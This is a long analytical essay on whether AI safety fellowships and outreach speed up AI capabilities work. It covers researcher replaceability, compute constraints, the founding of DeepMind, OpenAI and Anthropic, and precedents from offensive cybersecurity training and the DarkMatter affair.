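Companies have still hired quickly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports, citing the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic grew more than fivefold, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Those numbers include sales, legal and other staff, and they don't show how many of the new employees came from other AI companies.

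Some of the competition for staff only moves people between companies. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150 percent. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, reports an estimate that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. Meta hired at least seven members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, according to Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). The start-up still grew to around 130 employees, so it found other people, though perhaps not equally good ones.

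When a researcher moves between companies, the total number of researchers stays the same, but the move can still speed up AI. Chinese researchers told Wallstreetcn that companies hire for "recipes", the knowledge of which data mixtures, model sizes and training methods work. Researchers take that knowledge with them, which helps rivals catch up faster. A safety fellow who joins a frontier company straight from a program doesn't bring a rival's recipes, so this effect applies mainly to more senior alumni.

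High pay is therefore an imperfect measure of what one more researcher would add. 宁 argues that companies base their most extreme offers on what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. Such an offer can exceed the value of the researcher's own work, and a race between two companies could raise both their offers without adding to the field's total output.

Demand may also be less elastic than the figure of 2 in the worked case. The economics post from 80,000 Hours suggests that firms built on human knowledge can't easily replace staff with anything else, so pay affects how many people they hire less than it does at other firms. Researchers could still be hard to replace, because that also depends on the elasticity of supply. If e_d is 0.5, one more researcher adds 0.83 of a job when e_s is 0.1, but 0.14 when e_s is 3.

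Elasticities are hard to estimate. Measuring demand requires an event that changes the number of available workers without changing what employers want, and such events are rare. The same post illustrates the uncertainty with nursing. One study put the elasticity of nurses' supply to an individual hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. With e_d at 1, those values imply that one more nurse adds from 0.2 to 0.9 of a job.

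The supply of researchers is probably much more elastic over longer periods. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) finds that employment in computer-science-related occupations grew faster than in the rest of the American economy, especially before 2000, while their pay advantage stayed very stable. If growing demand barely raises relative pay, many people must be willing to train for the work. The data cover a whole profession, so they are weak evidence about the few thousand people at frontier companies. Still, they suggest that an extra researcher could add most of a job for the next two or three years and much less over twenty, as salaries draw more students into the field. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years should therefore assume that each extra researcher adds a larger fraction of a job than someone who expects it in the 2040s should.

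Most fellows are not yet senior enough to be hard to replace. Many people want junior research jobs, and Anthropic's fellowship rejects more than 98 percent of its applicants. For an entry-level job at a frontier company, 0.25 may be the better guess. But part of a fellowship's purpose is to get people past that stage. If a fellow finishes with skills that only a few hundred other people have, the program has made them hard to replace.

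These fractions make the direct spillover from MATS look modest. Kidd estimates that 2 percent of alumni do capabilities work at frontier companies, which would be about 13 people if the rate held for all 630 the program has supported. At 0.25 to 0.8 added jobs each, MATS would have added 3 to 10 people to a workforce that 80,000 Hours puts at under 10,000, and fewer if some of the 13 would have taken such jobs without MATS. The spillover could be larger if one alumnus proved exceptional, or if a much larger number of safety jobs turned out to help capabilities.

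### Where computing power limits research

Even a researcher who fills an extra job may add less than a full researcher's output, because AI researchers share a limited supply of chips. If a company with 1,000 researchers hires 100 more and buys no extra chips, each researcher gets about 9 percent less computing power, so some of the new hires' experiments replace ones their colleagues would have run.

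Hypothetically, 10 percent more researchers with the same chips might produce only 4 percent more research, so each added researcher would contribute 40 percent as much as an average colleague. If each newcomer to the field also raised total employment by 0.8 of a job, the gain would be about a third of an average researcher's output (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32). Limited computing power may also lower the 0.8, since a company that can't keep more people busy has little reason to hire them even if they become cheaper.

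The companies' spending is consistent with a severe need for chips. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi expects the company to need more.

Scarce chips make some people more valuable, however. In 宁's report, a headhunter explains the highest salaries by saying that training a frontier model can cost over $100 million, so someone who improves the training method might save computing worth tens of millions of yuan. That person substitutes for chips, unlike a junior engineer who needs a large share of them to test ordinary ideas. The shortage can therefore make a typical fellow less harmful in a capabilities job and an exceptional one more harmful.

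### The same discount on safety jobs

If we discount spillover because companies would have hired someone else, the gains in safety work may need a discount for the same reason. The table applies different discounts to the earlier example of 100 fellows, in which the program added 12 people to safety work and 7 to capabilities work.

| Extra jobs per safety entrant | Extra jobs per capabilities entrant | Safety researchers added | Capabilities researchers added | Break-even ratio must exceed |
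|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 7 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 9.6 | 1.75 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 3 | 5.6 | 1.87 |

If safety and capabilities employers are equally likely to have hired someone else anyway, the program's net effect shrinks, but a good program doesn't become a bad one or the reverse. That can happen only if one kind of job is harder to fill than the other. The case for fellowships depends on safety jobs being at least roughly as hard to fill as capabilities jobs.

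In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about this. They mostly described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even with funding, a safety organization can take on only as many juniors as its senior staff can manage, so it hires people who need little supervision. Some larger organizations also capped headcount internally. The interviews were not a quantitative study, and MATS chose whom to interview.

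If a shortage of supervisors limits the number of junior jobs, a junior safety researcher is like a medical student competing for a fixed number of places, and each new entrant may add close to zero jobs. Someone able to supervise four juniors could add five jobs, their own and the four juniors'. The simple market model doesn't allow for this because it assumes identical workers. Training a few people to lead teams would then do far more for safety than training many people to join them.

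A program's effect also depends on what happens to the people its participants displace. A fellowship might draw a physicist into a nonprofit's only junior opening, while an equally able runner-up joins a frontier company's pretraining team instead. The program's alumni list would show one success, but the program would have added nobody to safety and perhaps most of one researcher's work to capabilities. The result would have been much better if the runner-up had become an independent safety researcher or gone into government.

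Hiring for company safety teams may work differently. The people MATS interviewed said that frontier companies often fill jobs putting safety methods into products with their own engineers, who already know the systems. If an outside fellow gets such a job, one of those engineers may stay where she was, possibly on a capabilities team. Research jobs on safety teams are more open to fellows. The technology executive quoted by TechTarget listed AI safety researchers among the people that large companies pursue most aggressively, which suggests that experienced safety researchers are as hard to replace as some capabilities researchers.

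Pay gives another hint about the supply of people to safety programs. After its summer 2023 cohort, MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. Thirty-five percent said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which would have been enough for 85 percent of the alumni, and could then take about 18 more people in a cohort of 63.

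On a crude reading, cutting the stipend by a quarter would have lost 15 percent of the participants and paid for 40 percent more places, which gives an e_s of 0.6, an e_d of 1.6 and a result of 0.73. The formula assumes that pay adjusts until everyone willing to take part finds a place, but MATS turned away 85 percent of applicants that winter. One more applicant at the same stipend and budget would have added no places. The survey also left out people whom the stipend had already put off.

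### What fellows said they would otherwise have done

Replaceability concerns what employers would have done without a program's alumni. MATS has also asked its fellows what they would have done without MATS. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report the answers from the 60 people in the summer 2023 program, who could choose more than one option. Fifty percent said they might have done independent research, 46 percent said they might have built up their skills on their own, and 41 percent said they might have worked at a tech company.

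MATS found that 24 percent of its winter 2023–24 cohort said they would otherwise have researched alignment independently without a mentor, and 13 percent with one. It also found that 21 percent would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and another 13 percent would have taken classes.

The drop from 41 to 21 percent may reflect a change in the question, so it doesn't show that the second cohort had fewer people from industry. In the winter, fellows had to pick the single most likely alternative, although MATS's summary describes the question as allowing several answers. A fellow choosing between a doctorate and a summer at Google could have ticked both in 2023 but only one the following winter.

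Those who named a tech company might have worked on anything from payment software to language models. The few written comments are more specific. One summer fellow would have been "supporting ML capabilities research in a non-lead role". A winter fellow would probably have looked for a job as a research engineer at an AI lab, but said this might not have been realistic. Another would have gone to the Astra fellowship or, failing that, continued a doctorate.

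The answer about Astra shows that programs are partly replaceable too. If MATS had closed, some fellows and mentors would have moved to other programs, so adding up every program's successes overstates what the programs achieved together. Of the winter mentors who answered, 74% said that mentoring had taken time from projects they were already pursuing, which were mostly safety research. MATS should also subtract this lost work from its benefit, whatever its fellows do later.

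The answers are useful evidence about what each fellow would have done for a few months without the program. They suggest that more than a third of the winter cohort would have worked on alignment anyway, and that the program gave these people better supervision and peers but didn't bring them into the field. Of 17 summer fellows who answered an optional question, nine thought they would have spent the time somewhat less usefully without MATS, and eight thought much less usefully.

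The answers don't show who would have been working on frontier models three years later. A student who would have spent the summer studying alone might have joined OpenAI afterwards, and someone with a tech job might have left it for safety work without any help. Fellows were also guessing what they would have done without the program, and they were answering the organization that had just admitted them. MATS could learn more by asking both new fellows and rejected applicants where they expect to be working in three years without the program, and how confident they are. The rejected applicants' careers would then show how far such predictions can be trusted.

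Even on the most favorable reading, taking people out of technology companies for a summer is not the same as taking them out of capabilities work. If 13 of the 63 winter fellows gave up technology jobs and two of those jobs were at frontier companies, the same range of 0.25 to 0.8 jobs lost per departure means the program temporarily removed about half a job to one and a half jobs from frontier AI, because the companies would have filled the rest.

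### When AI systems do more of the research

AI systems now compete with junior researchers for some work. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. According to Zvi, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or having its AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

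The company makes these claims in a document meant to attract investors. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more research, since models can write a lot of code that nobody needs. Anthropic kept hiring quickly over the same period, so automation hasn't yet made its staff redundant.

A company that can run another copy of a model has a large alternative supply of labor. If that raises the effective e_s in the formula from 0.5 to 10 while e_d stays at 2, one more person adds 0.17 of a job's worth of work instead of 0.8. This applies only to tasks the models do about as well as the person. The copies also need chips, so a company without spare computing power can't expand this supply freely.

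For tasks that models do badly, automation could have the opposite effect. A researcher might spend 80 percent of her time running experiments and 20 percent choosing them and checking the results. If an AI system takes over the running, she can oversee five times as many projects, and hiring a second person with equally good judgment is worth five times what it was. Someone who only knows how to run experiments adds almost nothing. The hiring managers MATS interviewed expected something like this within two to five years. They said senior engineers already got much more from AI tools than juniors did, because juniors often accepted bad code without noticing.

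This affects both safety and capabilities work. A bootcamp that mainly teaches people to run experiments would cause less spillover each year, because frontier companies would need its graduates less, but it would also do less for safety. A program that taught good research judgment would become more valuable to both. Most safety employers MATS spoke to still wanted people who could run experiments quickly, although a majority of the technical ones expected people who devise new approaches to become more valuable within two years. Ngo's complaint about shallow three-month projects would then matter more, since participants in those projects practice the skills that AI systems seem likely to take over first.

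Frontier companies can use their newest models before anybody else and have far more computing power than nonprofits. If automated research depends mainly on those two things, it could speed up capabilities work more than safety work outside the companies. In that case, one more human researcher might contribute more at a nonprofit than at a frontier company, for as long as people remain better at some of the work. But if automated systems turn out to be good at safety research, the companies' own safety staff will have access to them, and a fellow who joins that staff could achieve much more than one who stays outside.

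## Whether safety outreach sped up AI development

Critics' most serious charge against the AI safety movement, which long predates any fellowship, is that early concern about AI risk helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies made powerful AI arrive sooner. The founders' emails, interviews and court testimony are good evidence of why they started the companies, but much weaker evidence of when the same technology would have appeared without these firms.

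### DeepMind

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who went on to co-found DeepMind, gave a talk about building artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran the conference, and the investor Peter Thiel funded it. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel. DeepMind later raised £2 million, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million.

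According to Business Insider, Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's home he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day.

The safety movement therefore gave Hassabis a way to reach Thiel, his main investor, but its fears don't seem to have motivated either man. Hassabis was already talking in 1997 about a program that could beat the best human Go player, and by Hodson's account he studied the brain because he needed to understand it to build AGI. Thiel told the 2009 summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, a runaway improvement in machine intelligence, taking too long to arrive.

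Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became a major funder of AI safety, also invested in DeepMind. According to a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, apparently written by Tallinn himself, his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

Worries about AI affected DeepMind's sale to Google in January 2014. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. The sale probably sped up DeepMind's research, since it brought Google's money and computers. Hassabis had enough cash to carry on alone and planned to pay for research by designing games, but DeepMind would surely have had less computing power that way.

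### OpenAI

Much more evidence is available about OpenAI because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company in 2024 and the case made many early emails public. In an email of 25 May 2015, archived by Tech Emails, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman proposed starting with seven to ten people and making safety a "first-class requirement".

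Both men had clearly encountered the safety movement's ideas. By one account they had read *Superintelligence*, and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. In January of that year, Musk also attended an AI risk conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies.

But the founders feared Google's control of AI at least as much as AI itself. Two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later told Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In April 2026 Musk testified that Google had once had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also gave a more personal reason, according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and Page had answered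 that this would be fine as long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist". Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of that remark.

There are reasons to doubt this version. Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose, so describing the founding as a defense of humanity helped his case. His biographer dates the quarrel to 2013, two years before the company began, and the emails show Altman proposing the project. The trial didn't settle the history either. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge had made clear she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers.

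OpenAI's founders also did not follow advice from people who shared their fears. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a blog post arguing that making AI openly available could be dangerous. Sutskever answered that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to powerful AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Safety writers had helped persuade the founders that AI would matter enormously, but they had little control over how the founders acted on that belief.

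Open Philanthropy's money did not get OpenAI started, contrary to what critics sometimes say. Its $30 million grant came in 2017, more than a year after the launch, when OpenAI had already announced $1 billion in pledges. The grant may have given OpenAI respectability among people worried about AI.

### Anthropic

Concern about safety explains far more about Anthropic's founding. Seven senior people left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 to start the company. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, said in 2022 that they had wanted to make a focused research bet with a small team that trusted one another. Dario argued that a safety company needed models close to the best available, because some safety problems appear only in those models. He also argued that it shouldn't race ahead of others or stir up excitement about giant models.

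Much of Anthropic's early staff and money came from people in or near effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried led the second a year later. Anthropic probably would not have started when it did without a community that believed advanced AI could be catastrophic.

Anthropic's founders were already building large language models at OpenAI before they left. After GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, Dario Amodei came to see scaling up language models as perhaps the fastest route to AGI. If safety-minded researchers sped up AI during this period, they may have done so more through their work at OpenAI than by leaving. Anthropic contributed at first by splitting one strong team into two competing ones, and only later by bringing in thousands more staff and a great deal of money.

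### How much sooner AI arrived

To estimate the acceleration, we have to guess what the same people and investors would otherwise have done.

| Company | A plausible alternative | Reason to expect a real delay |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Hassabis finds his first £2 million elsewhere | AGI was an unfashionable goal in 2010, and other investors might have taken years to find |
| OpenAI | Its founding researchers stay at Google, Facebook and universities | Those employers might not have scaled language models up as early or released them so widely |
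| Anthropic | Its founders keep building models at OpenAI | OpenAI would have faced one less serious competitor |

The table's second row matters most to the critics' argument. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that GPT models use, in 2017, so the main technical ingredient didn't depend on OpenAI. But OpenAI took the risk of making the models much bigger and then showed the public what they could do. Even one commenter who defended the companies' overall effect conceded that releasing GPT-3 had clearly brought powerful AI closer, with no direct benefit to safety.

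Competition could have multiplied the effect. OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders then created a rival to OpenAI. Fear of Google's lead also raised pay for AI talent within weeks of OpenAI's launch. On launch day, Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired, and OpenAI responded by raising each founding employee's salary by $100,000.

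An invented example shows why faster growth in computing power matters more than a single early model. With computing power growing about fourfold a year, a company that trains a model four times as large as anyone else would have is about a year early, and its rivals catch up. But if those rivals respond by increasing their own computing power fivefold a year instead of fourfold, after six years the whole industry is about another year ahead of the old trend.

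Some of that lead may be temporary. Chip factories and power stations limit how fast companies can grow, so a company that scales up early may reach those limits early and then slow down. Without OpenAI, a company that began scaling later would have had better chips and could have made up some of the lost time. Comparing how fast training runs grew before and after each company was founded would help somewhat, but better hardware and methods spread over the same years, which would make each company's effect harder to isolate.

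OpenAI was founded partly out of concern about AI, and it probably made large language models arrive sooner. No one knows whether the difference was a few months or several years, and the critics' case depends heavily on which it was.

An argument within the movement should also have counted against founding OpenAI. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, the Astral Codex Ten essay that compared AI researchers with oil companies, made the case for a single careful team with a clear lead, which could study safety at its own pace and release nothing until it was confident. In 2015 DeepMind had the lead. Someone who accepts the argument can still defend founding OpenAI, but only by believing that Google wouldn't have used its lead carefully.

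### The 2026 argument about the companies

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* cited the three foundings to argue that capacity-building had been strongly harmful so far, but added that it wasn't clear the foundings should count.

That caveat is needed because the movement played a different role in each founding. Its part in DeepMind's was mostly to run the conference where Hassabis went looking for Thiel. Its ideas influenced OpenAI's founders, as did rivalry with Google and personal ambition. It supplied many of Anthropic's people and much of its money. The critic also has to show that the foundings sped up AI, and that the extra speed did more harm than the rest of the movement did good, but doesn't attempt either in the comment.

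Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits just as broadly. He cited the movement's public record of early concern and its place as one of the few sources people turn to when they want to understand what is happening. He thought these benefits together could outweigh the acceleration.

The principle is fair, but it doesn't show which total is larger. The benefits also have to be compared with what would have happened without the outreach. Defenders of the companies have argued that warnings about AI became far more credible once the heads of the leading companies endorsed them. One skeptic answered that famous scientists already knew the arguments, and that large companies would have taken the risk seriously anyway once they saw impressive models. If the skeptic is right, the movement brought forward a debate that society would have had regardless.

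Habryka also pointed out that the costs and benefits affect each other. He thinks the biggest problem with most capacity-building is that it undermines what other capacity-building has achieved. A movement known for altruistic warnings loses some of its credibility if the public comes to associate it with people who got rich building the technology. Anthropic's success could therefore shrink the benefit that Habryka wants to weigh against the costs.

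Bergal doubts that the acceleration cost the world much useful time, and thinks a world without the movement would have had less time to prepare. That sounds odd for a slower world, but hypothetical dates make her reasoning clearer:

- With the movement and the companies, people start preparing in 2014 and powerful AI arrives in 2030, which leaves 16 years.
- With neither, AI arrives in 2032, but people start preparing only when chatbots impress them in 2025, which leaves seven years.
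- With the movement but without the companies, people start in 2014 and AI arrives in 2032, which leaves 18 years.

Bergal compares the first world with the second, and given these dates she is right. A critic can compare the first with the third and conclude that the movement should have warned people without helping anyone to build AI. The two extra years would also matter more than two earlier years because they come at the end, when the field is largest. A field of 1,100 full-time people does more work in two years than a field of 100 does in 20.

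It is hard to say whether the movement could have warned people about AI without prompting some of them to start AI companies. *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Musk said he talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone" and met President Obama in 2015 to warn him. Musk helped start OpenAI that same year, and later xAI, which is for-profit. Nobody could have warned the public for a decade while keeping the warning from people with the money and confidence to respond like this. But the movement could have refused to give them staff, money and approval, and it had the most control over these when Anthropic began.

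People who broadly support AI safety work are less sure of its record than its recruitment material suggests. One supporter who listed ways the work might backfire estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that it had done more good than harm so far, and said the number could easily change. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has said he has to live with the possibility that his overall impact will be negative.

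### How warnings can advertise AI

Warnings about AI can speed up its development even if they don't lead anyone to found a company. They usually contain two claims, that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that it could be disastrous. A reader who accepts the first but doubts the second may conclude that AI is the most important industry to join or invest in. Another may accept both and decide, as Altman did, that someone responsible should build it first.

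The warning can also make people cheaper to hire. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement launching OpenAI was to attract top talent, and its opening paragraphs promised to benefit humanity without having to make money. In February 2016 Brockman reported that an engineer earning $800,000 a year at Facebook was close to accepting an offer, at a time when new offers were worth about $300,000 a year. Brockman thought the engineer was worried about the pay cut, so pay still mattered, but the mission helped OpenAI compete with much richer companies.

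*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that Bergal lists among recent popular content on AI risk, also sent a mixed message. Its author, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He also started an investment fund that bets on AI's growth. A reader could reasonably come away wanting to work on safety, buy shares in chip companies or help the United States win the race.

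The companies also advertise themselves. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that fears of human extinction from AI go back decades and aren't a corporate publicity stunt. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. When a company leader's warning draws in a new engineer, it is hard to say how much the safety movement is responsible.

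### Why new publicity probably adds less

In 2023 a reader told MATS to stop worrying about drawing people into AI, because everyone already knew that AI was the best field for money, impact or status. MATS agreed that it was very unlikely to add to the hype, and said this was a large factor in deciding to advertise on social media that year. MATS had an interest in reaching that conclusion, since it wanted more applicants. But Bergal makes the same argument about capacity-building in general, and the history of the AI companies supports it.

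In 2010 one investor provided £1.4 million, which was 70 percent of the money DeepMind raised. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Persuading one more wealthy person that AI will be powerful can hardly change the pace of an industry that size, and there are probably few students left who haven't heard that AI is important.

This reassurance applies better to publicity than to training, because a general audience already knows that AI is exciting, while few people can get three months with an expert. MATS still chose people motivated by catastrophic risk, because access to mentors from frontier companies might attract aspiring AI researchers who didn't care about safety. It also worried about projects that were described as safety work but mainly made AI easier to sell.

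Publicity could also still speed up AI development where AI is less familiar as a strategic issue. Officials in a government that hasn't decided how hard to compete may respond to a warning about powerful AI by funding a national program. Outreach to a few such officials is more like the outreach of 2015 than advertising a student group is.

### Measuring the effect of publicity

In the 2023 survey by Bergal's team, some respondents credited Yudkowsky's writing, 12 named Bostrom's, and 12 named Toby Ord's, which includes *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. As with university groups, the survey can't show how many other readers went into capabilities work, so it gives only a partial view of the effects of warnings.

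Outreach can lead to a job at an AI company indirectly, as one of Bergal's examples shows. Gabriel Wu got a copy of *The Precipice* when he started at Harvard, joined a group that discussed existential risk over dinner, and later ran the university's AI safety team. Several people eventually convinced him to join OpenAI, where he works on alignment. Critics and supporters of safety jobs at AI companies would judge the book's influence on him differently.

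University enrollment is a poor measure of safety outreach's effect because other events drew people to AI at the same time. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and two years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in a match that, according to Hodson, 280 million people watched. If more students chose machine learning in 2017, the match is a more likely cause than the book. Applications to safety programs include people who responded to a warning by seeking safety work but miss those who responded by joining a pretraining team.

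A more useful survey would ask a random sample of capabilities researchers at frontier companies what led them into AI, without suggesting answers. Suppose there are 10,000 such researchers, 5 percent name writing or talks about AI risk, and half of those would have entered the field anyway. Outreach would then have drawn in 250 people. If each entrant adds 0.25 to 0.8 of a job, the workforce would be about 60 to 200 people larger, an increase of at most 2 percent. The sample should include researchers from each company in proportion to its size, since Anthropic probably employs many more people who entered AI because of the risk than other companies do.

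Companies could also check whether their job applications changed after a widely read warning. Jacob Coxon's posts about his resignation from Anthropic are a good test. If applications for pretraining jobs rose in the following weeks while applications for other technical jobs stayed level, that would be evidence that even a message meant to frighten people about this work can attract them to it. A fall would suggest that warnings now put some people off.

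## Precedents from offensive cybersecurity and biosecurity training

Cybersecurity and biodefense both depend on people who know how to do the harm they are paid to prevent. Over several decades, some of those people have used their skills elsewhere, and the results offer AI safety programs a rough guide.

### Why defenders learn to attack

Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Testers need much the same skills as criminals. Learning to attack also helps people who defend networks, because someone who has carried out an attack in a laboratory knows what traces it leaves.

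Hobbyist groups were the first to teach hacking. Companies founded by hackers then took over the teaching, followed by colleges, mostly community colleges (The Register, 2007). At a 2007 talk, educators criticized universities that refused to teach it. One educator, Bowne, said, "Colleges are not about sealing up information and hiding it away". Emporia State University in Kansas already offered a course called "Computer Attack Essentials".

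Opponents of these courses often object mainly to their timing. Ramezanifarkhani (2023), in *Why we should not teach hacking to IT bachelor students*, argues that students early in a degree lack basic knowledge and may misunderstand the ethics. She thinks a course meant to produce ethical hackers could instead make students bolder about taking risks. She argues from teaching experience and presents no data on what students went on to do.

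*Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, a chapter on laboratory exercises, uses data from student surveys and logs of students' malicious activity. It reports a potentially high risk that students will use their new skills improperly or illegally. It still strongly recommends attack exercises, as long as students also learn the ethical practices for each technique. *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016) recommends teaching attack and defense together and proposes steps to reduce misuse and the institution's legal liability.

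Logs of misbehavior, like lists of alumni and their employers, don't show whether a course changed what its students did. Students who want to break into systems may be more likely to choose a hacking course, so researchers can measure the course's effect only by comparing its students with similar people who didn't take it. The logs also provide no evidence that the recommended ethics lessons work.

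Some safeguards control the exercise instead of the student. *Teaching ethical hacking in information security curriculum* is a case study of exercises in which students practiced denial-of-service attacks on an isolated network. The isolation protected everyone else during the class, but students kept the skills when they left.

### How young people enter cybercrime

*Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), a report by Britain's National Crime Agency, examined how young people become hackers. It drew on academic studies, intelligence and interviews with offenders, though the agency warned that it had interviewed relatively few people. The agency gathered the intelligence between November 2013 and April 2016, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming Websites Influencing The Next Generation of Cybercriminals*.

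BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* gives an average age of 17 for cybercrime suspects, compared with 37 for drug offenses and 39 for financial crime. Out-Law (2017) reports that 61 percent of the hackers had started before they turned 16. Many began on websites about cheating at or modifying computer games, where they found free tools and people to impress. Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* describes a sense of accomplishment and a reputation among peers as their main motives, ahead of money.

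Most of these offenders had therefore started before any university could have taught them, so banning university courses would have made little difference to them. But careless teenagers may be easier to catch than trained professionals, in which case the report understates how many offenders learned their skills in a course or a job.

The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) found broadly the same routes, but also found that some people are drawn into crime through their jobs. The agency judged that they were probably opportunists using access and skills gained at work, and that few had sought the job in order to offend. Critics of AI safety fellowships describe a similar process.

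Minor computer misuse seems to be common among young people, while serious misuse is rarer. In a National Crime Agency survey, 20 percent of children aged 10 to 16 did things that broke the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against unauthorized access to computers. Among gamers, the figure was 25 percent. The agency also studied 67 young people in connection with attacks that knock websites or players offline, and eight of them went on to more serious cyber offenses.

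The agency responded with Cyber Prevent, a program that teaches young people about the law and steers them towards mentors, competitions and legitimate jobs. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) followed 1,041 people referred between December 2017 and April 2025. By September 2025, police records showed that six of them (0.58 percent) had committed another offense under the Act. Another 138 had committed only other kinds of crime, bringing the total reoffending rate to 13.8 percent.

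The agency described the program's 0.58 percent rate as about half the 1.14 percent rate of persistent cyber offending among British teenagers. This comparison is weak because the teenagers reported their own behavior, while the Cyber Prevent figure includes only proven offenses, and most hacking probably never leads to a conviction. The plausible range for the program's rate, 0.3 to 1.3 percent, also includes the teenagers' rate.

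The overall reoffending rate was less than half the national average for offenders, but the people referred may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. The evaluation had no comparison group, so it can't show whether or how much the program reduced reoffending, and the agency did not claim that the program caused the low rate.

The evaluation's results are also a warning for fields where misuse pays well. Among the 15 participants with an earlier record of fraud for gain, 40 percent reoffended, compared with about 13 percent of the others. The group is very small, but the result fits practitioners' view that people who want money need different help from people who are curious, and Cyber Prevent mainly offers curious people a legal outlet.

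### American intelligence staff at DarkMatter

The closest cybersecurity parallel to capabilities spillover involves experienced professionals. In June 2014, David Evenden was finishing his military service and his work for the National Security Agency (NSA) when a recruiter offered him a job in Abu Dhabi with CyberPoint, an American company licensed by the State Department to work for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Evenden says in Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program* that he believed he would be defending the UAE's networks.

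Evenden found that his team was spying for an Emirati intelligence service. The team's first targets were suspected terrorists, which didn't trouble him much. Then the Emiratis wanted information about Qatar's government and the travel of its royal family. Evenden says one of his managers was good at making new requests sound as if they fitted the team's mission. He had doubts early on, but breaking his contract and moving home would have cost him about $30,000, which he didn't have.

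When the Americans began to push back, the Emirates moved the project to DarkMatter, an Emirati company, at the end of 2015. Some of the team followed for much higher pay. Some analysts earned over $200,000, and some managers nearly $500,000. Evenden went home, and more than half a dozen colleagues also quit. Lori Stroud, who stayed, later questioned the surveillance of journalists and gave information to the FBI.

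Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke were among the managers who moved from CyberPoint to DarkMatter. According to HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel*, CyberPoint had repeatedly warned its staff that Americans could not lawfully do this work for DarkMatter without a separate license. The three moved without getting one. The team they supervised built systems that could get into tens of millions of phones without any action by the owners.

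These managers may have mattered so much because they were hard to replace. The US Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) alleges that DarkMatter had too little expertise for such operations before it hired the Americans. The new team worked in the same building and on the same terminals as it had under CyberPoint. If the department is right, these hires gave DarkMatter an ability it had lacked, so their effect was far greater than that of one more junior engineer at a company with thousands.

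Baier settled with the department without admitting or denying its allegations, but he had already accepted most of the underlying facts under oath. The Emirates might also have found hackers in other countries, though probably not a whole team that already knew its systems. The nearest equivalent in AI is a group of senior researchers leaving to start a company or strengthen a weak one.

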